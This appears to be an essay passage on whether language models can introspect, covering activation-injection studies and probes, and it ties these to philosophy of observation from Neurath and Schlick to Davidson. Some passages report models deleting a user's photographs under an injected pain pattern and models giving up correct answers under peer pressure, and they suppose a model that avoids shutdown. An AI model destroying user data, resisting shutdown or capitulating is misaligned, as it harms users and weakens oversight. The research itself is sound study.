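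The evidence on the other six models is weaker. All eight together scored at chance over 508 pairs, but some contributed only 10 or 12 pairs, so the test could have missed a modest ability in one of them. The matched-damage control also worked as intended only for Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral, the random change did about 40% more damage than the deliberate one, and for the other six Ferrara matched only the size of the change.

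The models failed even though their activations contained the relevant information. Probes at the altered layer distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and at later layers they made no errors on the 48 test items. The test could also register success. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes, using 400 random patterns, and tested it on 100 new ones. The trained copy was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Its AUROC was therefore about 1.0, and its *d′* of 5.15 was the highest possible with that many trials.

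The ordinary Qwen's stated confidence also reflected some of the information. It reported no change in both kinds of run, but its average confidence was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

Two other studies found that models of similar or somewhat larger size could report injections. In February 2026, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept during one message, removed it, and asked the model about it in the next. In September, Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten words and asked models to name the position or answer "none".

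| | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Ferrara | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | One, with 32 billion parameters | Eight, with 0.5–15 billion | Three, with 4–12 billion |
| What they changed | Added a concept | Mostly altered activations without adding a concept | Added a concept the model had done well on before |
| Question | Was there an injected thought? | Did your computation change? | Which position, if any? |
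| Result | "Yes" 39.9% of the time with an injection and 0.8% without, using the more helpful prompt | Chance | 44–66% correct positions, where guessing gives 10% |

Model size can't explain all of this. Llama-3.1-8B scored no better than chance in Ferrara's test, but found the right position 44% of the time in Zou and colleagues' test. It also gave many false alarms there, answering "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, but capability predicted success poorly among the others.

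The type of intervention probably matters more. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and kept the 300 concepts that model located most accurately. When they used random patterns of the same size instead, the models did worse than guessing. Lindsey's random patterns had to be much stronger than his concepts before Opus detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Ferrara's models may have been unable to report changes they had no word for.

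That can't be the whole explanation, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had changed. It answered correctly 37.7% of the time when the change was at layer 6 and 89.6% when an equally strong change was at layer 0. Half the trials used random patterns, so even if the model got every concept trial right, it must have located at least 79% of the random patterns at layer 0. Random changes are therefore not always hard to report, and failure at one layer is weak evidence of failure at another.

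Prompts had an equally large effect in the February study. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their Qwen model about an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with one present and 0.2% without one. These probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%, respectively, when the prompt included a text on how earlier activations can influence later processing, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. But the same text lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

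The researchers translated the activations at each layer into the word they favoured. After an injection, Qwen's middle-to-late layers strongly favoured "yes", but this signal weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore carry information about an injection through most of its layers and still answer that nothing happened.

Post-training may teach models to make such denials. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, the model reported 64% of injections instead of 11%, though false alarms rose from zero to 7%. But post-training also seems to teach models when not to report an injection. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B could distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Rubin and colleagues' OLMo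 could find the altered sentence without any post-training, but it only had to choose a sentence, not decide whether anything had changed.

These explanations are compatible, but no experiment has varied all of these factors together. Researchers could test them directly by applying both Ferrara's interventions and Zou and colleagues' to Llama-3.1-8B, and asking both questions about each intervention.

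Success also needs careful interpretation. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, a probe could often locate the altered sentence even in an untrained network with random parameters. The alteration leaves such an obvious trace that a model might learn to report it without being able to report much else. But Zou and colleagues found that part of the route from the trace to the answer runs through a few attention heads, the components that bring information from one position in the text to another. When they redirected these heads to a different position, the models most often named that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal processing, at least for the artificial changes they tested.

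### Does a model know itself better than an outsider could?

The operator cares more about what the model would do, and why, than about artificial patterns. Here, researchers can test for *privileged access*, which is information about a model that the model has but an outside observer doesn't. Suppose they give two models the same record of the first model's decisions on 1,000 sensor logs, then ask both to predict the first model's decisions on 100 new logs. If the first model gets 80 right and the second gets 70, the first may be using information that isn't in the record. It might also just be the better learner, so the researchers should repeat the test using the second model's decisions.

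In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as which of two options they would favour. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that the first model may simply have simulated its answer. A diner can predict what she would order by imagining the menu and noticing which dish appeals to her. This gives her an advantage over an outsider, even if she doesn't know why the dish appeals to her.

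Researchers can test a model's reports about its linguistic knowledge without injection. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so they can measure whether it assigns a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here", then ask it which sentence is grammatical. If the model has privileged access to its linguistic knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a similar model. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no evidence of this in 2025. Lederman and Mahowald note that the models tested were fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

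A more recent test was also negative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect each model's answers. Both became much better at predicting their own behaviour, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did. The waterworks operator could still use such predictions. If a model accurately predicts that it would not have reported bacteria had the chlorine readings been normal, she learns that its verdict depended on those readings, even though another model could have made the same prediction.

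Some apparent self-knowledge doesn't depend on activations. In one kind of experiment, researchers label sentences according to a model's activations, show the model some examples and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained only on the words did as well as the model. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

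Singh and colleagues also describe a more promising 2025 experiment, in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. This is like asking the waterworks model how much weight it gives to chlorine and how much to cloudiness. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have picked them up from human text. But they may have learned a fact about themselves during training rather than observed each decision as they made it.

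### Reports of feelings

Suppose the waterworks model reports to the operator that it dreads its nightly shutdown. Researchers could look for a pattern that represents dread, but finding it would not show that the model feels dread.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found an activation pattern that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bodily sensations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara added this pattern to the activations of three models during neutral tasks and asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. When Ferrara kept the pattern active during the question and the answer, at about the strength Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

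The pain pattern was easy for a probe to find, and it affected Qwen2.5-32B's choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16–29% with a pattern for sadness. With further training, models could also learn to report the pain pattern.

It is unclear what the models were failing to report. The researchers know that they added the pattern, but they have no ground truth about whether anything hurt. The pattern comes from text about pain and might represent only the topic, much as a reader can understand a description of a toothache without having one. When models completed the words "I feel:", the pattern led to words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but no completion mentioned physical pain. If the models had answered "pain" every time, they would have matched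 the researchers' label for the pattern, but this would not have shown whether they felt anything.

Consistent reports aren't conclusive either. If a model describes the same dread on different days, or five models from different companies describe it in similar terms, they may all be drawing on the same novels, diaries and stories about robots. Denials are no better as evidence, since developers can train models to deny having feelings. Ferrara tested Qwen models with that training partly undone, and they still didn't name the injected pain. Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi found that even asking a model to rate its emotional state changed that state.

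Reports of feelings could still become evidence. The philosopher Robert Long argued in 2023 that nothing about language models makes introspection impossible, and proposed training them to introspect. Developers could train a model on questions about its internal states whose answers researchers can check, without training it on what to say about feelings. They would then test it on *kinds* of state it had not learned to report. If it did well, they would have some reason to take its answers about feelings seriously, as the operator trusts a meter on unknown water after testing it with known samples.

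The analogy is weakest at the last step, because a meter measures the same quantity in both kinds of water, while a feeling may be quite unlike the states used in training. Current models don't reach that step. When Ferrara trained models to report some injected states and tested them on others, the models reported no state for many of the new ones and often gave the rest the names of similar states they had learned.

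A model that passed would give stronger evidence if its reports of dread rose and fell with an internal state that researchers had measured separately, and if that state also led it to avoid being shut down when nobody had mentioned feelings. This could establish that the model has a state that works something like dread. Whether the state involves experience depends on the philosophical question of what experience requires. If the right kind of processing is enough, an accurate report of that processing is evidence of experience. But the same report could be accurate about the processing while the model felt nothing, if experience requires a living body.

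## Does objective knowledge need both agreement and contact with the world?

If a model did feel dread, nobody else could observe it. People have a similar problem with one another. When someone sees blue, others can examine the blue thing but not her experience of it. In the 1930s this problem divided the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to explain how science rests on observation. Its founder, Moritz Schlick, thought that knowledge must make contact with reality through an observer's experience. The sociologist and economist Otto Neurath thought that science could use only what observers state in words that others can check.

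### Schlick and Neurath

The dispute concerned *protocol sentences*, in which scientists record what they observe. Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, had held that these records need no checking. Neurath (1932) disagreed in *Protocol Sentences*. In his example of a complete record, Otto notes at 3:17 that he said to himself at 3:16 that he had perceived a table at 3:15. Something can go wrong at every stage. Otto may have hallucinated the table, or he may have thought "bird" and written "table" to amuse himself.

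Neurath also imagined a scholar who writes with both hands at once. With his left hand he writes that he saw only a table in the room, and with his right that he saw only a bird. At least one record must be dropped, and neither has priority over the other. Neurath compared science to a sorting machine that rings a bell when a new sentence contradicts the ones already inside. People must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine, whoever wrote the sentence. Neurath gave no privilege even to a person's own notes. In his example, Robinson Crusoe's notes from yesterday have the same standing for Crusoe today as Friday's notes do.

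Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, objected that this would make a fairy tale as good as a chemistry textbook. A storyteller can describe a bizarre world without contradicting herself, and if the textbook conflicts with her story, she can demand that the chemists change the textbook. Consistency alone gives no reason to choose one consistent system of sentences over another. Language models make this objection more pressing, because one could write ten thousand consistent inspection reports about a water tank that doesn't exist.

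Neurath could answer that scientists should include only records that observers really made. But then a sentence's origin matters as well as its consistency, as Schlick argued. Schlick agreed that we rightly accept widely reported facts of geography without checking them, but he thought we do so because we know how people come to make such reports, not because most people agree. *Neurath's protocol statements revisited* reads Neurath more sympathetically, as sketching a theory of scientific testimony. On this reading, the names and times in his records would help readers judge an observer's report, although a forger can supply them too.

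Schlick's alternative was a momentary judgment, such as "Here now blue", which his English translator calls a *confirmation*. The words "here" and "now" have a meaning only while the observer attends to what they point at, so she can't understand the judgment without also seeing that it is true. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a star will line up with the cross wires of her telescope. The prediction passes its test at the moment she sees the two coincide. Schlick would trust such judgments over any amount of agreement. If every book and teacher contradicted what he saw, he would sooner think other people were dreaming than give up his own observations.

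But the astronomer's certainty lasts only while she is looking. Once she writes down what she saw and when, she has a hypothesis, which is open to all of Neurath's doubts. Her colleagues get only this hypothesis. Schlick admitted that the record is open to doubt and concluded that confirmations can complete a test but cannot serve as a foundation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, Neurath dismissed the view as metaphysics, and Carnap asked how anyone could translate a confirmation into the language of physics. Schlick answered that the translation is no longer certain but still has some support from the experience. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that scientists never get to use the certainty.

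*Hidden agendas knowledge and verification* gives the example of a tourist who checks his guidebook's description of a cathedral while standing in front of it. Schlick would say the tourist is comparing a sentence with a building. Neurath would say the tourist is comparing the guidebook's sentence with his own sentence about what he sees, and that either could be wrong. Neurath is right that the tourist's sentence could be wrong, but the tourist can't choose what he sees when he looks up, and a theory that mentions only sentences leaves that out.

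### Quine's observation sentences

According to Lehrer's *Schlick and Neurath* (1982), both men assumed that the truth of a sentence lies in how people verify it. Neurath required a test that different people could share, which led him to deny that there is any truth beyond their agreement. Schlick allowed private experience to verify a sentence. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine tried to combine the requirements of agreement and contact with the world. In his 1969 essay *Epistemology Naturalized*, he defined an *observation sentence* as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation.

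"This water is cloudy" comes close, because anyone who speaks English and looks at the glass will give much the same verdict, whatever else they know. "This water contains bacteria" does not qualify, because a microbiologist and a plumber may judge the same glass differently. Sensory stimulation provides the contact with the world and the shared verdict provides the agreement, though neither has to be infallible.

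It is hard to say, though, what "the same stimulation" means for two people. They have different eyes and look from different places, so they never receive exactly the same light. The definition also doesn't prevent everyone from making the same mistake. A wax banana produces nearly the same stimulation as a real one, so all speakers may agree that it is a banana. This wouldn't count as a mistake if "banana" meant whatever stimulation makes a speaker say "banana", but as Montminy (2003) notes in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, a speaker would then be right all the time. Error is possible only if the word is about something further away than the speaker's own senses.

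### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson, who was strongly influenced by Quine, argued that a thought needs two points of view before it can be about anything in particular, and that its object lies where two observers' lines of sight meet. He took the idea from surveying. Suppose a surveyor sees a tower due north but can't tell how far away it is. She walks 100 metres east and finds that the tower now lies exactly north-west, so it must be 100 metres north of where she started.

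He never set the argument out in full. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, reconstructs it in thirteen steps, which we can condense to eight:

1. What our simplest thoughts are about depends partly on what usually causes them.
2. Each has many causes along one chain. When Crusoe thinks "banana", the causes include the plant, the fruit, the light and the pattern of stimulation in his eyes.
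3. If Crusoe has always been alone, nothing about him determines which of these he is responding to.
4. If Friday responds to the same banana, and each notices the other's response, their two chains meet at the fruit. The stimulation in Crusoe's eyes plays no part in causing Friday's response.
5. This settles how far away the cause is, but not which aspect of it matters. Crusoe might be responding to the fruit, its colour or its shape.
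6. To settle the aspect, Crusoe himself must count some things as similar and others as different. He must also grasp that things can seem similar to him without being so.
7. People can get this idea of error by disagreeing about something in front of them and settling the matter in a way that doesn't depend on either one's word.
8. Therefore, only someone who has talked with others can have thoughts about the world.

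Animals can take the fourth step. Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, gives the example of deer that run because another deer has heard a predator. Verheggen holds that the later steps require language. Quine had already shown how much the fifth step leaves undetermined, with the example of a speaker of an unknown language who calls out "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. A linguist can't tell from this whether the word means a rabbit, a part of one or a stage in its life.

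If Davidson is right, agreement and contact with the world are both necessary for thought itself, not just for science. On his view, people need a shared world to have anything to disagree about, and they need each other for there to be a difference between being right and seeming right. A judgment that can't be mistaken, like Schlick's "Here now blue", would then be a poor model for knowledge of the world.

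### Could Crusoe discover his own mistakes?

Montminy tests the argument on a Robinson Crusoe who has never met anyone. He thinks a stick half under water is bent, then looks from another angle and finds it straight. He has learned that stones sink in his pond, but one winter day he throws a stone and it bounces off the ice. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, adds a case in which someone thinks he sees a man on a distant hillside, then walks closer and finds a small withered tree. In each case, a single observer seems able to learn that he was wrong by comparing his earlier belief with what he finds later.

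Verheggen replies that a lone creature would always be the only one settling its disagreements with itself. Crusoe could decide that he had been wrong about the pond, or that a frozen pond isn't what he had meant by "pond", so that his rule about stones still holds. If only his own decision determines which is correct, whatever seems right to him will be right, and he hasn't discovered an error.

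This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the ice alone fixes what Crusoe's rule meant. But the same argument seems to apply to two people. Crusoe and Friday could agree that a frozen pond isn't really a pond, and then only the two of them would decide what the rule meant. Adding a third person would just postpone the problem. A pair can't decide as they please, partly because each can refuse to agree with the other, and partly because the stone bounces whatever they decide. The stone also bounces whatever Crusoe decides when he is alone, so he probably has a way to find out that he is wrong before anyone joins him, though company gives him more.

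Montminy also raises an objection about timing. Suppose Crusoe looks at a banana and says "banana" the day before he meets Friday, and does the same a week later. On Davidson's view, only the second utterance is about a banana. Yet Crusoe may not have changed in any relevant way, since meeting Friday need not have taught him where bananas are. Montminy concludes that thought requires at most the *ability* to triangulate. Verheggen thinks this view takes for granted a Crusoe whose words we could interpret at once, without explaining how they came to have a definite meaning for him.

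### Do two observers share just one cause?

Ludwig denies that the two causal chains meet at a single object, as the fourth step requires. When two people watch the television news and both cry out, the picture on the screen is a shared cause of their cries, but so are the signal, the studio that sent it and the events in the report. The same is true of ordinary objects, because whatever caused the banana is also a shared cause of what Crusoe and Friday say about it. Unlike two lines of sight, which may cross at one point, two causal chains that meet can go on sharing earlier causes indefinitely.

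In practice, we pick out the banana because people find it more noticeable than its distant causes, as Davidson acknowledged. Ludwig objects that Davidson wanted to start from facts anyone could observe without already knowing what people think, and what we find noticeable is a fact about our minds. We also have to assume that the other creature notices the same things, which is reasonable between humans but might be false of a creature that senses magnetic fields.

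Verheggen replies that Ludwig is judging the triangle from the outside. The two viewers can ask each other whether they meant the fire or the presenter's tie, and they can turn off the set and go to look at the building. People do narrow down what they are talking about this way, but it may not exclude every strange interpretation. Montminy points out that we could take "banana" to refer to stimulation that comes from a banana, and reinterpret "ripe" and all the other words to match. Every sentence would remain true or false as before, just as in Putnam's permutation of the tank, the pump and the valve. Montminy doesn't find this worrying, because people think and communicate well despite it.

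An argument that appeals to the viewers' conversation could be called circular, because they can discuss the fire only if they already have thoughts, and the triangle was supposed to show what makes thought possible. Verheggen accepts that nobody can explain thought using only things that don't involve thought. She supposes that Crusoe has thoughts, argues that he could never have the idea of error, and concludes that he has no thoughts after all. This reasoning isn't circular, but it works only if Crusoe lacks the idea of error, and the frozen pond example suggests that he might have it.

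These objections still allow the weaker conclusion that two people in contact with the same thing can discover that one of them has been responding to his own position, eyesight or habits rather than to the thing. One person alone can discover the effects of his position by moving around, but this won't reveal a fault that he carries with him.

### Checking thermometers without a true temperature

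Instruments can have faults of this kind, and nineteenth-century physicists had to look for them without knowing the right answer, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To make a thermometer, people marked the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divided the space between into equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. But when a mercury thermometer read 50, one with alcohol read about 44 and one with water about 26.

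Nobody could check the thermometers against the true temperature, because measuring it required a thermometer they already trusted. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc had tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50, and the mercury thermometer came closest. But the mixture should be at 50 only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, and De Luc could not check that without a thermometer he already trusted.

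In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. A thing can have only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree when they are in the same bath. Regnault made thermometers of the same type that differed in some detail and checked whether they agreed. Mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, where their makers had set them, but above 300 they differed by several degrees because the glass also expanded, and not always in the same way. Thermometers that used the pressure of air agreed closely even when Regnault changed the amount of air inside.

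The disagreement showed that at most one of the mercury thermometers could be right at high temperatures, without showing which. The agreement among the air thermometers was weaker evidence, because air might expand unevenly in the same way however much of it there was, and then they would all be wrong together. Regnault knew this and chose air only as the best available standard. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular substance. With James Joule, he measured how real gases differ from an ideal gas. These measurements allowed physicists to estimate the air thermometer's errors, which turned out to be small.

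Regnault's test resembles Neurath's machine, because he rejected a type of thermometer when its readings contradicted one another. The test worked because the thermometers were in a hot bath and rose or fell regardless of what he hoped. It also depended on what he varied. A hundred mercury thermometers with identical glass would have agreed very well, and so would a hundred stuck at 20 degrees. To exclude the stuck ones, someone had to heat the bath and see whether the readings moved.

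### Can an AI be the second observer?

Quandt applies Davidson's triangle to teams of people and machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that responds to dirt is alone in Davidson's sense, and so is a machine that responds only to a person's commands. To form a triangle, the machine must respond to an object in light of how the person responds to it, and the person must respond to the object in light of how the machine does. Quandt thinks this mutual responsiveness comes in degrees and, past a threshold, the exchange becomes linguistic.

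Davidson set three conditions for a thinking machine. A human interpreter must be able to understand it, it must resemble humans in certain ways, and it must have the right history of observing the things that prompt its words. He therefore thought that Alan Turing's test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine, leaves out important evidence, because the messages don't show how the machine relates to anything around it.

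Current language models easily meet the first condition, but a model that has processed only text fails the third. A robot trained on images, language and its own movements comes closer, because it can respond both to a cup and to a person pointing at the cup. Even so, it may have learned most of its words from people's descriptions. Davidson's conditions concern whether a machine thinks, but the waterworks operator needs to know whether a machine's agreement is evidence about the water.

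Suppose she and a language model both read the sensor log and conclude that the tank is contaminated. Their causal chains meet at the log before they reach the tank, much as the television viewers' chains meet at the screen, so a failed sensor would mislead them both. The same is true of a human colleague who reads the log, but that colleague might remember inspecting a tank that gave similar readings, while the model has only what other people wrote about such tanks.

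Now suppose the model gets its own camera inside the tank. Its reports no longer depend on the log, so a faulty sensor won't mislead it, and it counts as a second observer of how the water looks. It still learned from people which water to call "cloudy". This makes the model easier to understand, since Ludwig is right that we interpret others by assuming they notice what we notice. But it also makes the model's agreement with people less informative, because the model may miss the same things they do.

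Developers could use Regnault's method to look for such faults. They could train several systems of the same design, vary the people who label the images or the kind of camera, and show all the systems the same water. If the verdicts differed, at least some would be wrong, and the developers would know this even if nobody yet knew the right answer. If the verdicts matched, the design would have passed one test, but it could still have faults caused by something the developers had not varied.

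The operator also needs a model that will keep disagreeing with her when it has reason to. In Hu's experiments, models often dropped a correct answer after seeing that their peers had voted for another. A model that gives way like this can't help her discover that she is wrong, even if its camera is excellent. If they disagree about whether the water is cloudy, repeating their verdicts won't settle it. She can instead lower a white disc into the tank while the model's camera follows it, because the depth at which the disc disappears doesn't depend on what either of them has said.
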